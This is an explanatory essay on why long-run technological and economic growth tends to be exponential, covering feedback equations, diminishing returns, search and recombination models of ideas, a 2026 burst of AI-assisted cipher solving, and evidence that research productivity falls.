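# Why technological and economic growth is usually exponential: diminishing returns, low-hanging fruit and feedback between many factors

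## Exponential growth, feedback and diminishing returns

Economic growth is a rise in what an economy produces, and technological growth is a rise in what a technology can do or a fall in what it costs. Where long records exist, both have often been roughly exponential, meaning that the quantity rises by about the same percentage every year and each doubling takes about as long as the one before. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, put the growth of US income per person at a fairly stable 2% a year over 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a chart of that record since 1870, in which 2% fits the average well despite a fall in income in the Great Depression and a rebound during and after the Second World War. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period without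 visibly changing the growth rate.

Better tools help people build better tools, and a richer society can pay for more research, so growth should keep speeding up. But people also tend to make the easy improvements first, which should slow growth down. For income to rise at a steady 2% a year for a century and a half, these two tendencies must have stayed close to balance, and it is not obvious why they would.

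### Terms

Economists and engineers measure the capacity of a technology or an economy, meaning what it can do, by output, performance, or cost per unit of performance. The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises per year. An economy of size 100 that adds 2 in a year grows at 2%, but at size 400 it has to add 8 to keep the same rate. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years, which is known as the "rule of 70". At 2% a year, income doubles in about 35 years. Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, which by this rule is growth of about 35% a year.

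A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, such as the techniques a society knows or the machines it owns. A flow is what a given period adds to the stock, such as this year's discoveries. In a feedback loop, an increase in some quantity leads, directly or through other causes, to further increases in that quantity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes such loops as feeding a system's outputs today back in as its inputs tomorrow, and says that arguably most technologies have them. The economist Robin Hanson gave a more concrete description in a 2008 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Chains of aid can form a loop, so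 that improving one type of tool eventually helps people improve that same type further.

The strength of a feedback loop depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another, with other inputs held fixed. If 1% more knowledge raises the number of discoveries made each year by 0.5%, the elasticity of discovery with respect to knowledge is 0.5. Diminishing returns set in when each further unit of input, or step of progress, yields less than the one before.

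### A toy equation

One short equation holds most of these ideas:

dA/dt = c·A^p

Here A is the stock (such as knowledge or the capacity of a technology), dA/dt is the flow that adds to it, and c is a constant that sets the starting speed. The exponent p is the elasticity of the flow with respect to the stock, so it measures the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(p−1). As A rises, the growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

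If A starts at 1 and c = 0.05, growth starts at 5% a year for any value of p. With p = 1, growth is exponential and A doubles every 13.9 years. With p = 0.5, the square root of A rises by 0.025 a year. It starts at 1, reaches 1.414 (where A = 2) after 16.6 years, and reaches 2 (where A = 4) after 40 years. With p = 1.5, the reciprocal of the square root of A falls by 0.025 a year. It reaches zero after 40 years, when A becomes infinite.

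| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 16.6 years | 13.9 years | 11.7 years |
| Second doubling | 23.4 years | 13.9 years | 8.3 years |
| Third doubling | 33.1 years | 13.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Growth rate when A = 4 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| A in year 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| A in year 39 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |

Every column has positive feedback. Even with p = 0.5, a larger stock produces a larger flow, but the flow grows more slowly than the stock. When A has quadrupled, the yearly addition has only doubled. Cunningham and colleagues call this regime "fizzling out", though A never stops rising. After 1,000 years it is 676 and still grows by about 0.2% a year. So the fact that technology helps to improve technology is not enough to determine the shape of growth. The feedback vanishes only when p is zero, and A then grows in a straight line.

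After ten years, the equation gives 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78 for the three cases. Ordinary measurement error would hide these differences, so a short record isn't enough to identify which case applies.

Rising difficulty, like feedback, doesn't by itself show whether growth is exponential. *Why AI may not foom* considers software that improves its own code. It sorts the possible improvements so that those with the most gain relative to their difficulty come first, then groups them into tiers that each double the software's quality. If software of twice the quality works twice as fast, the doubling time stays constant when each tier is about twice as difficult as the one before, which is the case p = 1. Under the same assumption, each tier is about 2.8 times as difficult as the last when p = 0.5, and about 1.4 times when p = 1.5. Later improvements take more effort in all three cases, even when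 p = 1.5 and quality reaches infinity in a finite time.

### What exponential growth is not

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant, though people often use the word to mean fast. A quantity that grows by 0.1% every year is growing exponentially, even though it takes about 700 years to double. A firm that starts with 100 customers and gains 50 every year grows by 50% in its first year, but its growth is linear, and after ten years its rate has dropped to about 8%.

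The early part of an S-curve is harder to tell apart from true exponential growth. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, then bends and flattens as it nears some limit. Bacteria are the standard example. Each cell divides into two, so twice as many cells produce twice as many divisions, and p = 1 follows from the biology. Jones notes that some bacteria can double every twenty minutes, and that a colony growing unchecked at that pace could equal the mass of the Earth in two days, but nutrients run out long before then. Multiplying the growth rate in the toy equation by (1 − A/1000) adds a ceiling at A = 1000. With p = 1 and c = 0.05, A then takes some 46 years to reach 10, only about two months longer than without the ceiling. By the time A reaches 500, however, the growth rate has halved.

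*All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* concludes that exponentials are always the wrong model of growth, since no growth lasts forever, and that long-run growth looks exponential only because one S-curve stacks on another. This is hard to dispute over the very long run, but it doesn't explain why new S-curves arrive at the rate and size needed to keep the total on a steady path. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the more useful point that a model can work over a finite range. An exponential that fits well over a thousandfold rise is a good description of that rise, whatever happens afterwards. The same holds for curves that rise towards infinity, which in practice must break down before they reach it.

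That paper also distinguishes accelerating growth from explosive growth. In accelerating growth, the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Explosive growth is the special case in which the growing quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. In the toy equation, any p above 1 produces both. But if the flow is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, the growth rate keeps rising, and is twice as high at A = 1,000,000 as at A = 1,000, yet A stays finite at every date.

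The historical record may also not be exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. This held across countries and periods, and the size of the yearly increase changed only rarely, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Linear and exponential growth are nearly impossible to tell apart over a decade or two. A quantity that starts out growing at 2% a year will, after 15 years, be less than 4% higher on an exponential path than on a straight line. Productivity is also only one ingredient of income, and Philippon's model still predicts ever larger yearly gains in living standards, so the finding is compatible with a long run of 2% growth in income per person. But it weakens any claim that exponential growth is a law,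 and it leaves open why the pace changes so seldom.

### The knife-edge

In the toy equation, only one value of p gives steady exponential growth. Economists call such a case a knife-edge. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, criticized a family of models that depend on one. In these models, output is exactly proportional to capital, which includes everything people can accumulate, even skills and knowledge. Robert Lucas had already pointed out that slightly diminishing returns leave such a model unable to produce permanent growth. Solow worked out what happens if returns are slightly increasing instead, so that 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output, a difference that might not even show up in data. If a country invests a tenth of its output and its capital is worth about one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. For this to take a million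 years, the exponent on capital could exceed 1 by only about 0.00001. Solow considered it unrealistic to count on exactly constant returns.

Exponential growth lasts forever only if p is exactly 1, but to explain a finite record like the American one, p only has to be close to 1. At 2% a year, income grows about twentyfold in 150 years. If the toy equation governed income with p = 0.9, growth would slow from 2% to about 1.5% over that twentyfold rise, which a casual reader of the chart might miss. With p = 0.5 it would drop below 0.5%, and with p = 1.5 it would climb to almost 9%.

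Some economists have looked for weaker conditions that still produce exponential growth. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) argued that returns to knowledge may diminish for a while, increase for a while, or alternate, as long as the number of extra discoveries from one more unit of knowledge settles at a positive constant in the long run. This allows many more histories, but it doesn't explain why returns should settle there rather than fall to zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that p = 1 seems an unlikely coincidence only if one assumes that the flow of discoveries is a power of the stock of knowledge and then draws the power at random. If the form of the equation is also unknown, the odds depend mostly on which forms one is willing to consider.

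Jones (1998) accepted this difficulty in *Population and Ideas*. Jones wrote that all growth models are linear in some sense, meaning that each contains a flow exactly proportional to its stock, and that growth theory must find where this proportionality has a convincing justification. An obvious candidate missing from the toy equation is growth in the number of researchers, which can keep progress steady even when p is well below 1.

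*Hard takeoff* (Yudkowsky 2008) also uses the knife-edge, to argue that once an AI system redesigns itself, the loop should either peter out or explode, because diminishing returns are unlikely to be exactly right for gradual progress. A reader, Phil, objected that Yudkowsky had just said the path of such a system couldn't be calculated, so he had no basis for calling the middle course improbable. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing where the asteroid will go. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but the same reasoning, applied in 1870 to an economy full of feedback loops, would have made the steady growth of the next 150 years look nearly impossible. Yudkowsky's defence against that comparison was that the human brains doing the improving had stayed roughly constant, and that self-improving AI would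 change that. Whether or not the defence works, the history is a reason to look for a mechanism that could keep growth steady before trusting an estimate that steady growth is unlikely.

### The argument in outline

Hanson's writing contains much of one proposed mechanism. In the 2008 exchange Hanson granted that sets of tools sometimes hit on conditions that favour rapid mutual improvement, and claimed that such "storms" usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count no more than three in all of human history did enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially. A later passage, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes in order to dispute Hanson's conclusions, explains the steadiness of the world economy's doubling times by the fact that innovations are typically tiny beside the economy as a whole. Put together with standard growth theory, the explanation runs as follows:

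1. Many factors, such as technologies, skills, institutions and stocks of capital, feed one another.
2. Each factor meets diminishing returns.
3. No single innovation is large relative to the whole.
4. Inputs to research grow roughly exponentially.
5. Therefore growth is usually exponential, with rare jumps.

The first premise gives a reason for growth to accelerate, and the second gives a reason for it to slow. Together they don't determine how the two effects balance, as the three columns of the toy equation show. The third explains why growth is smooth, since one project's success or failure hardly changes the total if each year's progress consists of thousands of small gains. But a smooth curve can still bend upwards or downwards, so the claim that the growth rate stays level depends heavily on the fourth premise.

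One explanation of exponential growth does not need the fourth premise. *Stories for exponential growth* (VipulNaik, 2014) considers a technology whose performance is the product of many quantities. If engineers improve one quantity by 5% this year and another by 5% next year, performance rises by 5% each year, so growth is exponential even though no gain feeds back into the next. The essay also notes that this explanation does not account for the timing of improvements. Engineers could improve two quantities in the same year, and the tenth may be harder to improve than the first. Many multiplying factors can therefore make growth roughly exponential, but the rate is steady only if improvements keep arriving at a steady pace.

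The word "jump" in the conclusion covers two kinds of event. One is a single gain worth many years of progress at the earlier trend, after which the old pace may resume. The other is an abrupt and lasting change in the growth rate, like the three that Hanson counted. A technology can show the first without the second. The third premise bears most directly on the first kind, because it makes a sudden large gain unlikely. Many small innovations could still raise the growth rate permanently if they helped one another more strongly than before.

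## Low-hanging fruit: why later improvements cost more

People usually illustrate the premise that every factor meets diminishing returns with fruit pickers, who strip the lowest branches before they fetch a ladder. They apply this image to almost any case in which further progress requires more resources, so it covers several mechanisms, which differ in how much they slow progress and in what could relieve them.

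### Mechanisms that go by this name

The simplest reason for diminishing returns is that people who can roughly tell which improvements are cheap or valuable make those first, leaving the less attractive ones. This can happen even if possible improvements never run out. There are probably endless ways to make a slightly better cup, but *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing*, an essay on innovation, points out that the gain is now too small to justify looking for them. The essay suggests that much the same is probably true of fertilizer, because the Haber-Bosch process already makes it cheaply from air.

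In other cases the stock of problems is fixed, and people use it up. Begeek's *Enigma* (2026) reported in September that codebreakers using AI models had read two more messages from the German Enigma cipher machine, and that only seven unread ones seemed to be left. This line of work ends once those seven are read, even if the last is no harder than the first. A finite stock can also slow progress before it runs out. If people solve 10% of the remaining problems each year, starting with 100 equally hard ones, they solve ten in the first year and about four in the tenth.

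The economist Benjamin Jones described a "burden of knowledge" that falls on researchers. Each generation inherits more knowledge and has to learn more of it before reaching the frontier. New researchers therefore train for longer, or they specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams. If careers end at 65 and training lasts until 30 instead of 25, a researcher has 35 productive years instead of 40, an eighth fewer, even if the problems at the frontier are no harder than before. Better teaching could lighten this burden, but it would not fix a shortage of good problems.

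Output per researcher also falls when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If two teams each have an independent 50% chance of finding a result this year, the chance that at least one finds it is 75%, so the second team adds half as much as the first. Unlike the depletion of easy ideas, this loss depends on how many people are working at once. If most of the researchers left, duplication would fall immediately, but the easy discoveries would still be gone. Giving a project to 100 people for ten years, instead of 1,000 people for one, therefore reduces duplication but not the depletion of easy ideas.

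Economists have informal names for these effects, several of which appear in Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). Researchers "step on toes" when they duplicate each other's work and "fish out" a field when they use up its ideas. By contrast, they "stand on shoulders" when old ideas help them find new ones. For example, nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors.

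Observers usually see only the net effect of fishing out and standing on shoulders, which the exponent p in the toy equation measures. If p is below zero, each further unit of progress takes more work than the last. If p is between zero and one, as in the earlier case of p = 0.5, each further unit takes less work, but each further percent takes more. So the growth rate per researcher can fall even while old ideas still help researchers find new ones.

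### The foragers

*Scott Alexander on the argument from low-hanging fruit* (2022) reproduces a thought experiment about these effects that Alexander proposed in April 2022. Foragers set up a camp and eat what grows around it. On the first day they barely have to walk. As they strip the ground near the camp, they have to walk further, and eventually they need long expeditions with skilled guides. Some fruit hangs so high that only very tall people can reach it, so the first seven-foot forager still finds plenty near the camp. Wolves eat anyone who is out at night, so foragers can only go as far as they can reach in a day.

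Distance from the camp stands for how much a scientist must learn before finding something new, height stands for talent, and the day stands for a working life. Alexander used this analogy to predict that early scientists would make more and larger discoveries than later ones, would more often be amateurs, and would be younger when they made their discoveries. These trends should be slower among the most brilliant scientists and should not hold in fields that earlier generations had no means of entering.

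Suppose that food covers the ground evenly and the foragers bring home one load per trip. The bare area grows in proportion to the food taken, so its radius grows with the square root of the number of loads. After 100 loads the foragers walk ten times as far per trip as they did after the first, and after 10,000 loads they walk 100 times as far. If they walk the same total distance every day, eight times as many days bring in only four times as much food. This corresponds to p = −0.5 in the toy equation. The wolves add a hard limit, because the foragers can't use food that lies more than a day's walk away.

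The model explains several trends with few assumptions, but it is hard to test because it combines two mechanisms. Foragers take the nearest food first, and because it doesn't grow back, they have to cross the bare ground every morning to reach more. If later foragers bring home less, we can't tell from the harvest alone whether food is scarce or the walk is long. The difference matters in practice because a road would shorten the walk but wouldn't add food. Textbooks are like roads for science because they let a student learn calculus in months, without repeating the work of the people who invented it.

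The model also supports some of the predictions better than others. Distance explains why early scientists should make more discoveries, but a further assumption is needed to explain why their discoveries should also be larger, such as that big discoveries are easier to see from the camp. The decline of the amateur has other plausible causes too, such as universities and governments now paying people to do research. And the model describes the harvest per forager, so a camp whose population grows fast enough can bring home more food every year even as each member brings home less.

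The foraging model's most serious omission is that scientific discoveries regularly become parts and tools for later ones, whereas eating a root doesn't make other roots grow. Alexander's fifth prediction allows for new fields, which amount to new camps on fresh ground, but the model doesn't explain where new camps come from or how often people found them, which is the important question for long-run growth. The post that reproduces the thought experiment also points out that good ideas are no more evenly distributed than diamonds. The foragers know roughly what they will find and how far away it is, whereas researchers often know neither.

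### Drawing ideas at random

A search model represents this ignorance by treating each research attempt as a random draw from ideas of varying quality. People use only the best idea found so far. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Samuel Kortum, 1997) builds a theory of economic growth on this process.

In such a lottery, the chance that the next draw beats the best of N earlier draws is about 1 in N. Charles Jones compares this to weather records. After 1,000 days in an unchanging climate, the chance that today is the hottest day yet is about 1 in 1,000. This holds for any continuous distribution of quality, so improvements always become rarer as researchers try more ideas. The size of each improvement depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly ideas become scarce as their quality rises.

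The best of N randomly drawn ideas will typically have a quality near the level x that only one idea in N exceeds. If quality follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the share of ideas better than x is e^(−x). Setting this equal to 1/N gives x = ln N, the natural logarithm of N. If quality follows a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail, the share is x^(−a), where a larger a means a thinner tail. Setting this equal to 1/N gives x = N^(1/a), which is the square root of N when a = 2.

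| Draws so far | Chance that the next is a new best | Typical best, exponential | Typical best, Pareto (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 4.6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | 1,000 |

The actual best varies randomly around these values, especially in the Pareto case. With the exponential distribution, each row adds 4.6 to the best, but the first 4.6 takes 100 draws, the next takes 9,900 more, and the one after that takes 990,000 more. Each extra gain of 1 multiplies the total number of draws by about 2.7. With this Pareto distribution, doubling the quality of the best idea always takes four times as many draws in total.

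Neither distribution produces a constant growth rate if research effort is constant. If researchers make 100 draws every year, they reach the first row after one year, the second after 100 years and the third after 10,000. Even in the Pareto case, the growth rate drops to about 0.5% a year after a century and 0.05% after a millennium. If the total number of draws instead grows by 4% a year, the best idea improves by about 2% a year indefinitely in the Pareto case. In the exponential case it improves by about 0.04 units a year, which is only linear growth.

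Kortum used the Pareto case to explain why US research employment had risen sharply over forty years while the number of patents stayed roughly constant and productivity growth did not rise. Suppose an economy makes a million products and the total number of draws for each grows by 4% a year. Since the Nth draw has a 1-in-N chance of setting a record, inventors set about 0.04 records per product each year, or 40,000 altogether, however many researchers there are. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985.

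For a constant number of patents to produce steady growth, the average patent must keep bringing the same percentage improvement. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version of the theory, showed that this requires a Pareto distribution. That version assumes that the supply of undiscovered techniques never changes and that old discoveries don't help with new ones. Kortum left such help out only to keep the model simple. The theory therefore shows that growth can stay exponential even if discoveries don't build on earlier ones, as long as the population or its skills keep growing. If neither grows, people in the model eventually stop doing research and productivity stops rising.

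However, when Kortum set the model's parameters to match the share of people and money that goes into research, industrial research accounted for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth. Jones was also uneasy about having to assume a Pareto distribution. Economists usually explain the Pareto distributions found in city and firm sizes as results of growth, so it is awkward to make one the cause of growth.

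### Combinations of ideas

The lottery also treats every idea as a fresh draw, although many inventions combine existing things. Jones gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Jones also cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades.

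The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes, and twenty give more than a million. With 266 ingredients, according to the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe.

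Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) presents a model in which growth comes from combining existing ideas. Weitzman compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed new ones. Researchers combine two old ideas into a candidate and spend resources testing it. If it succeeds, it can be combined with other ideas.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives the example of a society with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. Of these pairs, 1% turn out to be useful, so after testing them all, the society has 149 ideas. It then tests the 6,076 new pairs and reaches about 210. The next four rounds bring the total to roughly 320, 600, 1,900 and 18,000. The early rounds look like ordinary growth, but in later rounds the new ideas far outnumber all the earlier ones.

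In the essay's example, each pair then costs $1 million to test, so the whole US economy of 2020, worth $21 trillion, could test 21 million pairs a year. When the society has about 1,900 ideas, it has 1.6 million untested pairs, and testing them all would take less than a tenth of the economy. In the next round it has 153 million, which would cost about seven times everything the economy produces. From then on, the budget limits how many pairs can be tested. If ideas raise income and society spends a fixed share of its income on testing, the number of tests grows with the number of ideas, and growth becomes exponential. As Weitzman put it, the ultimate limit is the ability to process ideas into usable form rather than to generate them.

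This is an attractive explanation of how an accelerating process could settle into a steady one, but it brings back the knife-edge. The flow of new ideas stays proportional to the stock only if a test always costs about the same and the useful share of candidates stays at 1%. Growth can slow and even stop if complex ideas become steadily harder to combine, and it can become explosive if they become steadily easier to combine. Weitzman's budget limit removes the combinatorial explosion, but it doesn't explain why p should equal 1.

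### Combinations with a thin tail

Charles Jones combined Weitzman's recombination of ideas with Kortum's random draws. In his model, N ingredients can make 2^N recipes, each with a random quality, and the economy uses the best one. If quality follows the exponential distribution, the best of K recipes has a quality of about ln K, which is about 0.69N when K = 2^N. A hundred ingredients therefore give a best recipe of about 69, and two hundred give about 139. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe. The number of recipes grows faster than exponentially, but good recipes become so much rarer as quality rises that the quality of the best one grows only exponentially.

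The same happens, at different rates, with several other common distributions. With a normal distribution (the bell curve), the quality of the best recipe grows half as fast as the number of ingredients, so 2% growth in ingredients gives 1% growth in quality. Jones's model replaces the Pareto assumption, but it still requires the number of ingredients to grow exponentially, which it gets from a growing population of researchers.

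Patents can help compare the two theories. With a Pareto distribution, a typical record beats the old one by a constant percentage, so the same number of records each year is enough for steady growth. If the distribution has a thin tail, the percentage shrinks with each record, and steady growth requires exponentially more of them. The US patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019, 186,000 of them to US inventors, so the stability in patent numbers that Kortum set out to explain has ended. Jones calculates that under Kortum's theory, the increase in patents would have raised economic growth eightfold, which did not happen.

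Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase. To avoid this problem, Jones used a count by Kelly and colleagues of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over a century, but unevenly. It collapsed during the Second World War, stayed fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then increased about eightfold by 2002. Academic publications have grown more steadily, by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970. This evidence fits many small improvements better than a constant flow of large ones, though publications and patents are imperfect measures of useful ideas.

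A harder problem for the model is that somebody has to evaluate all those recipes. Each extra ingredient doubles their number. At 2% growth, an economy with 100 ingredients adds two in a year, which quadruples the number of recipes. An economy with 1,000 ingredients adds twenty, which multiplies the number of recipes about a millionfold, and no research budget grows that fast. If every evaluation had a fixed cost, the number of evaluations could grow only exponentially, and with a thin tail progress would slow down.

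Jones's answer is that people can dismiss most combinations without effort. The economist George Akerlof once remarked that most possible combinations are like chicken ice cream, which people can reject without testing it. Chess grandmasters often find the best move without going through billions of lines of play. Jones also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that sterile combinations never enter an inventor's mind. These examples make it plausible that experts can skip many combinations, but they don't show that this ability keeps up with the explosive growth in the number of recipes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers get worse at sorting through combinations as the set grows, and progress slows without ever stopping. The three economists doubted that AI could remove this limit permanently, because every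 search method fails once there are enough ingredients.

Jones also simplifies by treating the quality of each recipe as independent of the others. Two recipes that share 99 of their 100 ingredients are probably about equally good, so researchers learn less from trying the second than they would from trying an unrelated recipe. Jones expects the result to hold if this similarity in quality fades quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients.

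### Why some combinatorial models explode

Other models also create new technologies by combining existing ones, but without the restraints. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) starts from pairs of existing designs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of designs, so p is about 2 and the total reaches infinity at a finite date. A more general version came from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", meaning the new things that people could make next from what already exists. In *The TAP equation* (2022), each period adds some fraction of all the combinations of two, three, four or more existing objects, with lower success rates for larger combinations, while some old objects disappear. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), the number of objects in a model of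 this kind grows slowly for a long time and then reaches infinity in finite time. The model is meant to explain why early humans had perhaps a dozen kinds of tools for so long and people now have so many.

In these models, every success counts as one more object, as useful for further combinations as the earlier ones. Trying combinations uses up nothing that could become scarce, and success rates don't fall as objects accumulate. Weitzman stopped the explosion by making tests expensive. Jones left the recipes free to evaluate but measured progress by the quality of the best one, so the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of recipe quality. The table shows how the best idea improves under different tails, from thinnest to fattest. Demographers use the Gompertz distribution for human lifespans, and a lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows a bell curve.

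| Distribution of quality | Draws grow exponentially | Ingredients grow exponentially, giving 2^N draws |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | slower than linear | linear |
| Normal | slower than linear | exponential |
| Exponential | linear | exponential |
| Lognormal | faster than linear, but the growth rate falls | accelerating |
| Pareto | exponential | accelerating |

The difference between the exponential and lognormal rows matters because lognormal quantities are common. If ideas improve productivity by random percentages instead of random amounts, the lognormal may well be the natural choice, and Jones's model then produces accelerating growth. Thin tails and recipes together therefore don't guarantee exponential growth, but they allow it for a family of familiar distributions, whereas the toy equation allowed it for only one value of p.

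Historical data haven't settled which kind of model is right. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* found that the US patent record since 1980 fits growth proportional to roughly the square of the existing stock. Patent law also changed during those years, however. An earlier stretch fits ordinary exponential growth, and the period that includes the world wars and the Great Depression fits something slower. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reproduces the broad shape of world population, economic output and US patents with a combinatorial model. This shows that combination could produce such curves, but they could have other causes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that a model in which growth only accelerates also struggles to explain the steady growth of the past hundred years.

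### New tools and the ciphers of 2026

Whether a problem is easy depends on the tools people have. A ladder lets all of Alexander's foragers reach fruit that only the tallest could reach before. In the search model, a tool can reduce the work each draw takes, as when a machine tests light bulb materials that Edison's assistants would have tried by hand. A tool can also add an ingredient that nobody had before, or reduce the burden of knowledge by replacing years of training.

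Suppose a field has 50 open problems that take between 10 and 100 hours to solve, another 50 that take between 100 and 1,000, and another 50 in each further tenfold band. Nobody is willing to spend more than 100 hours on one problem, so once people have solved the first 50, the field appears exhausted. If a new tool then makes everyone 100 times as fast, 100 more problems come within reach at once. People solve them in a burst, and the field appears exhausted again. If tools instead improve steadily, becoming ten times as fast every decade, about five problems a year come within reach and there is no burst. Even a constant number of solutions per year therefore requires exponentially better tools, and that rate can last only while harder problems remain.

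Something close to the burst happened with historical ciphers in autumn 2026. *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, took six hours to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, and checked the result with Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. According to Tomokiyo, people using AI solved most of the ciphers on that list between mid-September and October.

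The letter went unread for 217 years mostly because of neglect, so its age is little evidence that it was hard to decode. The text was in an online archive, but Church said historians had more important problems to solve. Without digital tools, the work might have taken weeks. The model reduced the effort enough to make an attempt worthwhile. It also did work that usually takes different specialists, so it eased the burden of knowledge as much as it sped up the search. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reported that the model both transcribed the symbols from a blurry scan and broke the code.

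Bruce Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) took the solution of a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes as a sign that AI is good at tasks with a lot of searching and testing. Commenters on the post linked to a claimed refutation of that solution, and Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) raised the wider question of how reliable such results are. Some of the autumn's solutions may turn out to be wrong, but there were dozens of them, and most of Tomokiyo's list was solved within weeks, so a few errors would hardly change the overall result.

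Tomokiyo expected some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. More attempts per hour don't help much when a text is so short that many readings fit it. *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026), a February post on Tomokiyo's blog, describes a French ambassador's letter of 1574 with an undeciphered paragraph that may have been too short for analysis. Sergey Ryabov solved it by finding another letter, from 1578, in which someone had written the plain text in the margin. For ciphers like this one, a better way to search archives would be more useful than faster attempts.

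The burst is good evidence that a field can look exhausted and still hold many problems that a better tool makes easy, but it is much weaker evidence about the trend. People can solve most of a list in a month only once, and the pace afterwards depends on how fast they find new ciphers and how fast the tools improve. The burst also could have happened without a sudden leap in AI that month. If many ciphers require about the same level of skill, a tool that improves smoothly will reach that level and solve them nearly together. If people kept solving the harder ciphers at the new pace after the easy ones were gone, that would indicate a lasting change in the trend.

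For the burst to sustain itself, the solutions would also have to help people build better tools, and a decoded report of troop positions from 1809 does very little to improve the next AI model. The burst's effect on historical research may last longer. At Notre Dame cathedral in Paris, historians trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of medieval Latin records, which would have taken several decades by hand. The project's leader, Julie Claustre, said this makes new inquiries possible. Large-scale transcription could also uncover coded letters that no one has yet catalogued.

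## Evidence that progress gets harder

If later improvements take more work, a fixed number of researchers should produce slower percentage growth as a technology advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) looked for this pattern in the US economy, computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms, and found it almost everywhere. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2020. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy calls the paper one of the past decade's most influential on the economics of innovation.

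### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, and 2,000 researchers later produce the same 2%, research productivity has halved. Many theories of growth assume that research productivity stays constant, which implies that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing exponentially forever, and that doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

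The economists calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing total research spending by the average earnings of male college graduates. A budget of $100 million counts as 1,000 researchers when graduates earn $100,000, but as 500 when they earn $200,000. This method includes spending on laboratory equipment. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers if employers pay them less, so a field doesn't look less productive just because it has to hire weaker people as it expands.

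The method also depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each raises productivity by a constant percentage on average. They grant that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

### From the whole economy to single firms

For the US economy, the measure of output is growth in total factor productivity, and the measure of input is national investment in research and development (R&D) and in other creative work such as software, books and films. Since the 1930s, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in researchers, because growth in total factor productivity slowed by less than half. At this pace, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research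 effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

A national total could be misleading, however. If an economy makes twice as many products with twice as many researchers, each product still has the same number of researchers and may improve as fast as before. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied single technologies, where researchers aren't being spread across more products.

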